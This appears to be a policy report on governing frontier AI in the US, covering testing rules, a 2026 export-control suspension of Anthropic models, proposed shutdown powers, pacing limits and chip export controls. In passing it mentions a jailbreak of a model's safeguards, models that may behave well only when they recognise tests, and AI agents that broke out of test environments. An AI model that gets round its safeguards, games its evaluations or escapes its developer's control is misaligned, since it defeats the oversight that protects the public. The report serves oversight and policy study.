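The Institute for Security and Technology considers transparency the part of OpenAI's blueprint that is most ready to enact, because companies already publish safety frameworks and reports that Congress could use as templates. A workable rule would still have to specify what these documents must contain, and somebody would have to settle disputes over redactions. Whistleblower protection is also easy to draft, since financial law and California's SB 53 provide models.

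A law could also regulate how developers test without deciding what score is safe. It could require them to disclose the number of trials, how hard they tried to elicit the model's capabilities, the safeguards in place and the statistical uncertainty. It could also make them keep the records someone else would need to repeat the tests. Compulsory cyber tests on a shared set of simulated networks look feasible now, as do regular checks that biological safeguards are switched on and hard to defeat.

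A numerical limit on the risk of losing control and a legal trigger based on a precise rate of automated research are not feasible yet, because both need better measurement. Better measurement is also needed to support any claim that a model has passed because it behaved well in tests it may have recognised.

Legislators have good reason to act before that research is finished. METR's most informative work depended on data that Anthropic chose to share, and a statute could require similar access at every large developer. Waiting also has a downside, because if METR's estimate is right, a two-year delay would allow about four years of progress at the earlier pace. Regulators have worked without exact limits before. The United States licensed nuclear reactors under a duty of "adequate protection" for about three decades before its regulator adopted numerical safety goals in 1986.

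A weak test could reassure people more than it should. Developers would learn to pass it, and the government might need a long public rulemaking to replace it. The Institute for Security and Technology also warns that Congress could override working state laws before the federal tests exist, leaving nothing in force. Congress could avoid this by keeping the state laws until the federal system is running.

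Congress can also decide, without any new science, what happens when the evidence is missing. OpenAI's blueprint would let the developer go ahead when a review runs late. The institute suggests a time-limited extension, so that a shortage of examiners would delay a release rather than let it go ahead before the review is finished. Until the tests improve, the choice between these rules could matter more than the wording of the safety standard.

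## Who could stop or slow a model, and on what grounds?

No US statute gives an official the specific power to shut down a dangerous AI model. In June 2026 the government used its export-control powers and ended up shutting down two models. Bills drafted since then would create that power, but they differ on who should decide, how much danger would justify an order, and how soon a judge should review it.

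### The June 2026 suspension

On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order ruling out compulsory licensing, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* (2026). Ten days later, the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive ordering it to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). US export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even inside the United States, so the directive covered foreign users there and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

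The letter didn't explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic believed officials had heard of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic was describing the evidence against its own product, and outsiders can't compare its account with the government's because officials published no assessment.

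The government lifted the controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* The models had been unavailable for 19 days.

An existing power mattered more in this case than a purpose-built one, which was still a proposal. The directive took effect the same day, while the FRONTIER Act has been in committee since July. But the directive cut off American customers only because Anthropic couldn't easily separate them from foreign ones. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company with such controls could obey an identical order and keep serving Americans. Export controls would also do little about a model that only American staff use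 inside a laboratory.

The government's freedom of action had drawbacks. In the Cato Institute article *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, Londoño (2026) argues that the episode was worse than an "FDA for AI", because the FDA at least follows an established process and decides on technical grounds. In this case, nobody outside the government knew what had made the models too dangerous or what would make them safe enough, and Anthropic had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted. Londoño also warns that the White House could use such powers to retaliate against companies that skip its voluntary tests. Taking part may not protect a company either, since Anthropic says it had worked with the government to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

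Secrecy doesn't fully explain why there is no standard. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that the government has long published thresholds in its export rules, such as key lengths for encryption, while keeping its assessment methods classified. It could similarly tell developers which capabilities would trigger a review without showing them the tests.

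Going to court would have been difficult. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main statute in this area, exempts decisions made under it from the ordinary rules for judicial review of agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but it can't simply ask a judge whether the evidence was good enough.

### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's U.S. House text defines "imminent" as "present or impending" and gives no probability or number of days.

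The process would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The Secretary would normally have to warn the developer and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem, but could skip this step if the danger was too urgent. The order would last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the developer would see all the information behind the order, and the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", which the bill doesn't define.

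To keep the restrictions in place, the Secretary would then need to issue a final order with written findings. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it any number of times but would need to make a new finding each time. The Secretary would have to lift an order early if the risk had passed.

The developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then appeal. The court could overturn the order if it was "arbitrary" or "capricious". That standard mainly tests whether the Secretary considered the evidence and explained the decision sensibly, so a judge could uphold an order they disagreed with. The order would stay in force during the case unless the court decided otherwise.

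No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A provisional order could therefore shut down a developer's flagship product for 45 days, more than twice as long as Anthropic's shutdown in June, before a judge considered the evidence. If the Secretary let the order expire without issuing a final one, a judge might never consider the evidence. The Secretary couldn't repeat the order on the same facts.

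A final order could also rest on thin technical evidence. Before making the finding for the order, the Secretary would have to prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the Secretary had already published. If there were none, the Secretary would not need to prepare an assessment, which would give the office a reason not to publish the better tests it is supposed to develop.

In other respects, the process would be clearly better than what happened in June. Every order would have to describe the source of the danger and the conditions for lifting the restrictions, and Congress would receive a copy within three days. An order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained substantially on its outputs, so a developer couldn't avoid it by fine-tuning the model and renaming it.

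The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not prevent a repeat of what happened in June, because if the government cited "national security" without explanation, the developer would have to convince a court that the real reason was the kind of risk the bill covers.

### What would disobedience cost?

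Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day. One violation that lasted for a full provisional order would therefore cost at most:

45 × $10 million = $450 million

The fine is 9% of the $5 billion revenue threshold for the bill's top tier. But that threshold applies to revenue over 36 months, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A company at the threshold would average about $1.7 billion a year, so the fine would be 27% of one year's revenue.

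The fine would frighten the leading companies much less. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI describes Anthropic as a trillion-dollar company, and $450 million is less than 0.05% of that. Executives would probably worry more about the bill's criminal penalty of up to 10 years in prison for wilful violations.

### Asking a judge first

Anthropic's October draft bill would require the Commerce Department to convince a judge before it could stop a model. CNA reports that the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, exceed the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The judge could suspend internal use as well as release. No other federal department or official could suspend a model.

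Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, or one that enabled fraud. The objection about deaths applies equally to the FRONTIER Act. The objection about fraud applies less, because the Act's definition includes theft by deception that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, if the harm is large enough.

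Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, defended the draft in a statement that Mowshowitz reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino argued that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse, and compared the court procedure to existing ones for urgent workplace and chemical dangers. He accepted that the standard must not be so high that the government could never use the power. He also said the draft would leave export controls in place, which is hard to reconcile with a clause barring every other agency from suspending a model. If he is right about export controls, the government could still repeat the June suspension.

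Mowshowitz replies that some AI accidents can't be undone, so the government should take a model down first and argue afterwards. He adds that Commerce might have to get its evidence from an evaluator the developer had chosen.

US safety law contains both approaches. A federal workplace inspector who finds an imminent danger needs a court order to shut down the work, although a judge can issue a temporary one without first notifying the employer. A federal mine inspector can order miners out immediately. In both cases, a danger to one person can be enough. Cimino's comparison therefore supports using a judge, but not a threshold of more than 50 casualties.

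Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Bullock conceding that someone who cares about safety might prefer the draft's weaker shutdown power if they didn't trust the president with a stronger one.

### Europe's power and the kill switch bill

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate", even if no disaster is imminent. The Commission can first discuss the problem with the company and make the company's promises binding. It doesn't need a judge's permission, though the company can challenge its decisions in the EU's courts.

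The maximum fine is 3% of global turnover. For a developer with $15 billion in yearly revenue, that would be $450 million, the same as in the FRONTIER Act example, and for one with $50 billion it would be $1.5 billion. But the power applies to the European market, so a US developer could withdraw its model from Europe and keep selling it elsewhere.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | Export controls in June | EU AI Act |
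|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Executive branch | European Commission |
| On what grounds? | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk from three sources | National security, without details | Action is "necessary and appropriate" |
| What proof? | Preliminary determination, then written finding; "adequate evidence" at a hearing | Enough to convince the judge | None published | Reasoned decision |
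| How long? | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | Not reported | 19 days in practice | No fixed limit |
| What appeal? | Hearing, then court after a final order | Court involved from the start | Very limited | EU courts |
| What penalty? | $10 million per violation per day; up to 10 years in prison | Not reported | Up to 20 years in prison under the main statute | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

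The AI Kill Switch Act has a looser trigger than either of the other US proposals. Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems* reports that Homeland Security could order the shutdown of systems it deemed capable of causing "catastrophic harm". This could justify an order against a leading model even when no harm was imminent.

### Amodei's five principles

All these powers depend on somebody recognising a dangerous model. In November 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation that would also slow development when nobody had identified a specific danger. Common Dreams (2026) summarises the five principles:

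1. Developers would assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
2. Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
4. A powerful new model would have to wait, possibly for 60 to 90 days, before helping to build a more advanced one.
5. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

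The fourth proposal is the most novel. Amodei wants a waiting period to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the wait would give people time to study each model before it builds a successor, and a qualified agency could extend it. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

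Suppose a company finishes a new frontier model every 120 days. With a 90-day wait, each model could help build its successor for only the last 30 of those days. If automation cut the cycle to 60 days, the model couldn't help build its immediate successor at all. The rule would restrict a company more as its research sped up, but the company could keep using older models throughout, so progress wouldn't stop.

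Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, under which its newest model could still help for 106 of the 120 days in the same example. The company has also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said this freed staff for security work and helped them find and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The number doesn't show how serious the issues were, but it suggests a delay can produce useful work.

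A statute would have to specify when the wait begins, which models are powerful enough to need one, and what counts as "helping". Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, so it would matter a great deal whether the rule covered routine programming. Anthropic exempts safety research, but the same tools can often serve capability research too. If a company released its model during the wait, a competitor could use it to build a stronger one unless the rule also covered that.

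### Too weak, or too easy to abuse?

Some safety advocates think the plan would allow far too much. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the waits were too short and that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Representative Greg Casar wants to ban superintelligence instead. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that regulators can't reliably tell which models will be dangerous. Reviewing each model might then give companies official approval without making anyone safer.

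Their argument is strongest against the second and fifth principles, which need good tests. It is weaker against the waiting period, since a fixed wait applies to safe and dangerous models alike. The wait would give researchers time to study the model, but it might end before they understood it.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supports the first three principles but asks what would make them effective. He worries that a company could satisfy a rule on risk reports with a document written for the regulator and base its real decisions on a different one.

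Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei's plan for controlling AI includes no way to control the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies to write the rules in their own favour. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office". The June suspension makes his objection about officials hard to dismiss.

A fixed waiting period would leave officials less room for favouritism, because it would apply to every covered company without a finding against any of them, though the power to extend it would restore some of that discretion. For emergency orders, Congress could let the Secretary act immediately but make the order expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already put roughly that limit on restraining orders issued without notice. This would preserve the FRONTIER Act's speed and involve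 a judge a month earlier.

Bullock doubts that Anthropic will support a strong bill, because the only federal bill it has promoted, the October draft, contained little of what Amodei's essay recommends. In October, Cimino explained the omissions by saying that the ideas about pacing were so new that Anthropic was still working out whether and how to turn them into law. Amodei has since promised to make passing as much of the five principles as possible one of his top priorities. Bullock says it would be easy to test this promise by writing the bill the essay describes, then asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it.

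## What can export controls and chip monitoring do?

Developers train frontier models on specialised chips. Governments can control these chips much more easily than software, because only a handful of companies can make them, while anyone with a model's weights can copy them for almost nothing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three.

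Chips are also countable, and the number a company holds limits what it can train.

### From chips to training compute

The calculation needs four numbers:

training compute = chips × operations per second × share of that speed achieved × seconds

US export rules rate each chip by its "total processing performance" (TPP), which is its top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) puts the TPP of Nvidia's H100 at 15,832. Dividing by 16, for 16-bit arithmetic, gives about 990 trillion (roughly 10^15) operations per second.

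Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that speed. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and in that time one H100 performs:

10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 FLOP

A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days. With their servers and cooling, the chips would draw roughly 45 megawatts, about as much as 37,000 American homes. That much demand is hard to hide from an electricity company. Belfield expects the largest runs to need about 5 gigawatts by 2030.

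A developer with half as many chips could do a 90-day training run in 180 days, so a chip count helps estimate what a company could train but doesn't show whether it has done so. The count also becomes less informative as algorithms improve.

### Six instruments

The table lists the main ways to use chips for oversight, starting with the most ready.

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Information | Who receives it |
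|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | In force | Chip, buyer, destination and use | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department |
| Remote-access rule | In force since 19 November | Computing power that foreign data centres supply to Chinese companies | BIS, through licence applications |
| Customer checks | The same rule expects them | Who owns and controls a data centre's customers | The chip seller, which must be able to show BIS |
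| Reports of large training runs | A 2023 order required them; since revoked | Planned runs, security and test results | Commerce Department |
| Location checks | In the defence bill | Where a chip is, and signs of diversion | Exporter, then BIS |
| Chips that attest to their use | Research proposal | Whether a chip is working, and perhaps on what | An auditor |

### Export licences

A company needs a licence from BIS to ship advanced AI chips to China. In January 2026, BIS began to consider applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. The conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, testing by an outside US laboratory, and customer checks, according to Baker McKenzie. The seller must also give BIS a list of intended cloud users in China and several other countries, according to Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get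 Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

How strict a licensing system is depends on the officials who run it. Lau and colleagues report that by May, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If each chip was as fast as an H100, that would be enough for 27 of the 90-day runs at once. Tencent could buy 150,000 of the chips and Alibaba 75,000, and the Pentagon now lists both as Chinese military companies. But the sellers had not shipped any of these chips by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped sending H200s to China.

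Buyers can also avoid the licence. Some Chinese companies may have bought Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). The loophole appeared in May 2025, when the Trump administration said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from the Biden administration. A year later, BIS said in guidance that such subsidiaries had needed licences since 2023. But Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the guidance let "bona fide operators" keep using chips they already had, and didn't define the term.

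Smugglers take a simpler route and ship chips to a third country, then on to China. The November rule therefore requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. In the first five countries, buyers with US headquarters are exempt if the seller sends BIS a monthly report. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the report must list the parties, their parent companies, the destination, the product, its TPP and the quantity. The reports give BIS a good record of sales but don't show whether anyone moved the chips afterwards.

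### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip may still be able to rent one, which a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop. A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

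That threshold equals 758 H100s. At 40% of top speed, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 FLOP, but about four months to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. The limit is therefore low enough to obstruct a Chinese company trying to train a strong model abroad, even a model that uses far less compute than the thresholds in US safety bills.

The rule also applies after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting chips to a Chinese company and passes the threshold, it needs a licence even though the chips haven't moved. Centres that already supplied a "significant volume" of computing power to such companies must have a licence by 17 February 2027, and applying by then isn't enough. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) points out that this part of the rule doesn't define "significant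 volume". It is also unclear whether an operator must add together the computing power it provides to separate Chinese customers.

The threshold covers one data centre or several "linked" ones, which work together over a network. A company could rent 700 H100s at each of 46 unconnected centres without exceeding it. To train one model on all 32,000 chips, the company would have to connect the centres, which would probably then count as linked. It could still stay under the threshold by splitting up chips used for smaller experiments or for serving customers.

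A bigger gap is that the rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips have not been exported. It also exempts systems that only recommend products or content. The operator must report such an arrangement to BIS, but might struggle to tell whether a customer is training a shopping recommender or a chatbot.

The rule's legal basis is uncertain too. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the user no chip or software. It also supported a Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, but Congress has not passed the act. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS now says that an older rule has covered some rentals since 2023, including those where a Chinese company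 uses more than half of a data centre's computing power.

### Checking the customer's customers

Companies do most of the work of enforcing this rule. A chip seller must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the centre can't or won't provide enough information and the seller doesn't resolve the problem before the sale, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use, so the seller loses the usual advantage of not asking.

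The checks extend to the customers' own clients. A Singaporean start-up might rent chips and use them to train a model for a company in Beijing, which counts under the rule as serving the Beijing company. But the data centre may have no contractual right to ask what its customer is doing. Ownership checks also rely heavily on documents from the customer, so a shell company that lists a false owner could pass.

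An independent source of information would help officials detect diverted chips. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Officials could then compare a centre's chip imports with its power use. A centre that imported 10,000 chips but draws only enough power for 2,000 may have sent the rest elsewhere.

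### Reporting large training runs

All of these instruments concern foreign users, but President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also covered US developers. According to Belfield, companies had to tell the government before a frontier training run (above 10^26 FLOP), describe how they protected the model from theft, report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

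The order depended on developers to count their own compute honestly. Belfield suggests that data centres could send auditors anonymised usage reports as a check. If 32,000 chips ran continuously for three months and nobody had declared a training run, the auditor could ask why. There might be an innocent explanation, because serving millions of users also keeps chips busy.

Reporting is still among the least burdensome requirements a government could impose. Developers already know how much compute they plan to use, and a report doesn't require anyone to judge whether the model is safe. The rapid end of the 2023 system is a reason to put the requirement in a statute, which a new president can't revoke alone.

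### Chips that report where they are

The Chip Security Act would make exporters keep track of their chips. The original May 2025 version would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require "location verification" on advanced chips before export. Licence holders would also have had to tell the head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security if they had credible information that a chip was in an unauthorised location, according to the bill text from the House Select Committee on China.

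One way to verify a chip's location is to send it a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server that sent the signal. A chip that replies that quickly to a server in Singapore can't be in mainland China. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. The weak point is the secret key that identifies the chip, because someone who extracted it could answer from another machine.

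In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could meet them. Foster has nothing from them in writing. However, on 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require many overseas cloud customers to use its own software, which can track where chips are, and this makes it hard to maintain that tracking is infeasible.

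The bill became more flexible on its way through Congress. A marked-up draft from the House Rules Committee changes chips "outfitted with" a security mechanism to chips "secured by" one, which leaves room for protection outside the chip. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March gives Commerce a year and allows periodic on-site audits instead of signals. It doesn't require companies to add location tracking or remote shutdown, and Commerce could waive some rules to protect US competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

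In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. An operator that knows when an audit is coming could move evidence off the site beforehand. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, and Commerce could fix this by requiring surprise audits in its rules.

Even perfect location data would not show who was using a chip. A chip in Malaysia would pass a location check even if a company in Shanghai were renting it.

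Chips that attest to their own use could partly answer that question. In one proposal that Belfield describes, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to random chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects trade secrets but reveals little. A more advanced chip could sign a record of its work for an inspector to compare with the developer's account. Owners would have a reason to tamper with such chips, so inspectors would still need to check them in person. The millions of chips already in use would lack any new hardware features, so this approach would take years to cover most computing power.

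### Have the controls worked?

Smuggling is a serious problem, but its size is uncertain. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The office of Senator Mike Rounds cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The Senate has passed Rounds's bill, which would give whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the fines that result from their information.

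In March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. An indictment in November 2025 alleged a smuggling route through Thailand and Malaysia. These cases show that the government can find big smugglers, but we can't tell from them what share it finds.

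Enforcement can also be slow. Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, before the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add the company to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed firms, until 23 November 2026. By then, news reports had linked a former Megaspeed executive to Chinese intelligence and to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

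Most of the evidence on Chinese developers comes from people who have taken a side on export controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the controls, says Chinese founders have named computing power, rather than money or engineers, as the main limit on their growth. It also quotes Chris McGuire, a former US official, who said the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

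Opponents reply that the controls are helping Huawei catch up. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to treat commercial satellites as munitions. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the US industry lost business. He fears the same will happen with chips and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

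By McGuire's ratio, those 572,000 chips would have at most the computing power of about 114,000 of the best US chips. In theory, that is still more than enough for a 10^26 training run. So the controls can make frontier AI scarcer and more expensive in China, but they probably can't keep Chinese developers below the thresholds in US bills.

The satellite comparison is a fair warning, but chips are harder to replace than satellites. Export controls also keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, which can't quickly build a competitive chip industry without them. China was trying to make its own chips before the US restrictions began, so the controls can't be the only reason for Huawei's growth. The controls may well be slowing Chinese AI companies now while helping Chinese chipmakers later. To decide whether that is worthwhile, policymakers have to judge how much the next few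 years of AI progress matter, which they can't do from trade figures.

### Why chip bills are moving

On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the final approval needed to include three chip bills in the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had already agreed and that the bills had changed little in negotiations. Leaders had not yet released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it.

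The Chip Security Act is one of the three. The MATCH Act would push allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China, and would apply US controls to their companies if negotiations failed. An earlier version would have banned those companies from servicing some machines already in China, but the current version would require them to get US permission.

Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, chips above one power limit would need a licence, and chips above a higher limit could not go to China. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on Blackwell-class chips, while Lau and colleagues described the November draft as a permanent ban. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) explains that Congress could also block a licence by joint resolution, much as it can with arms sales. The president could veto such a resolution, so Congress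 would usually need a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Licensing frontier models has far less momentum than chip export controls. Crowell & Moring expected Congress to consider chip exports before the end of the year but leave the model-safety bills to the new Congress in January.

Chip controls already have a statute and an agency, so BIS could issue the remote-access rule without a vote in Congress, and the rule took effect before the public had commented. A licensing law for models would first have to create most of the legal authority and administration it needs. Rules about chips are also easier to write, because a lawyer can calculate that a data centre with 758 H100s is over the limit, whereas no such calculation exists for "unacceptable risk".

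The coalition is also broader, because Republicans and Democrats can both vote to keep chips from China's military without agreeing on whether AI might escape human control. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2 and the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0. In the Senate, Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren are sponsoring the AI OVERWATCH Act together. The White House hasn't endorsed the bills, but it added the language on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

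The defence bill solves the problem of finding time for a vote, because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. But a measure can still be removed before the bill passes. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, taken out.

This year Nvidia was much weaker. Huang admitted in November to an affair with the former Megaspeed executive, whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset, and he briefly lost his job. Members of both parties used the scandal to demand that Congress pass the chip bills. They could do so within days because committees had already debated and amended the text. The scandal created the opportunity, but without detailed text Congress would have had little to attach to a bill that was nearly finished.

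### The limit of controlling who holds chips

Export controls and chip monitoring do not make American models safe. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google buy their chips legally, and the November rule exempts many US companies even when they build data centres abroad. The AI agents that broke out of test environments in 2026 belonged to US developers, so even a perfect export system would not have stopped them. The government used export law against Anthropic in June, but only by treating foreign users as the problem.

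Belfield proposes using chip controls for domestic safety by requiring a developer to comply with safety rules before it can accumulate enough chips for a frontier training run. This would give a regulator a powerful way to enforce a licence, since a company can't train the model without the chips. The regulator would still have to decide what counts as safe, and tracking chips doesn't help with that.

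## What would an "IAEA for AI" inspect?

A country that restricts its own developers will want to know whether its rivals are doing the same. Export controls can slow a rival down, but they don't show what it is training. People who want an international agreement with inspections often take the IAEA as their model. Sam Altman of OpenAI is one of them, according to Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*

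### How nuclear safeguards work

Safeguards are the IAEA's checks that a country isn't diverting nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. They begin with the country's own account. Each facility counts and measures its nuclear material and lists the type, amount, form and location, as Krawec (2026) explains in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*. Inspectors then visit to count containers, measure radiation and take samples for a laboratory. Finally, the IAEA checks whether the figures balance:

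material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a storage site starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 60 kg and ships out 40 kg. It should hold 520 kg. If inspectors measure 517 kg, they have to decide whether the missing 3 kg is a measurement error or a diversion. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a country would need for a bomb, so inspectors know what size of discrepancy matters.

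Between inspectors' visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the nuclear material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes IAEA figures of more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals.

These methods work best at sites the country has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them, and the IAEA then negotiated wider access with countries willing to grant it. Its analysts now compare what a country reports with what inspectors find and with outside information such as news reports and scientific papers. They reach a conclusion about each country roughly once a year.

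If the account doesn't add up, the IAEA's board of 35 governments can find the country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council. The IAEA itself can't punish the country, but the Council can impose sanctions.

### Which tools would carry over?

Krawec looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. She considered how technically difficult each would be, who would have to cooperate, who would want it and how long it would take. Many of the agency's tools rely on measuring nuclear material, but several don't depend on radioactivity.

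A database would be the easiest to copy. IAEA software gathers news, government publications, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Analysts then correct the tags and discard irrelevant items. Krawec rates an AI version as highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without anyone's permission.

She gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Countries can tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about uranium exports. Developers could similarly publish their compute use or the results of adversarial tests, but developers would publish only what they chose to.

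The inventory list gets a low rating. A data centre operator could easily list its chips, servers and networking equipment, but no international body has the power to demand the list.

These ratings mostly reflect how soon each measure could start, not how much an inspector would learn from it. A database of public information would probably miss a secret training run. The chip list is much harder to obtain, but without it an inspector has nothing to check the data centre against. The table combines Krawec's inventory idea with measures from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

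| Nuclear step | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Country declares its material | Register of chips by site and serial number | No body can require it |
| Inspectors count and measure | Inspectors count chips and measure power and network traffic | A count doesn't show what the chips are doing |
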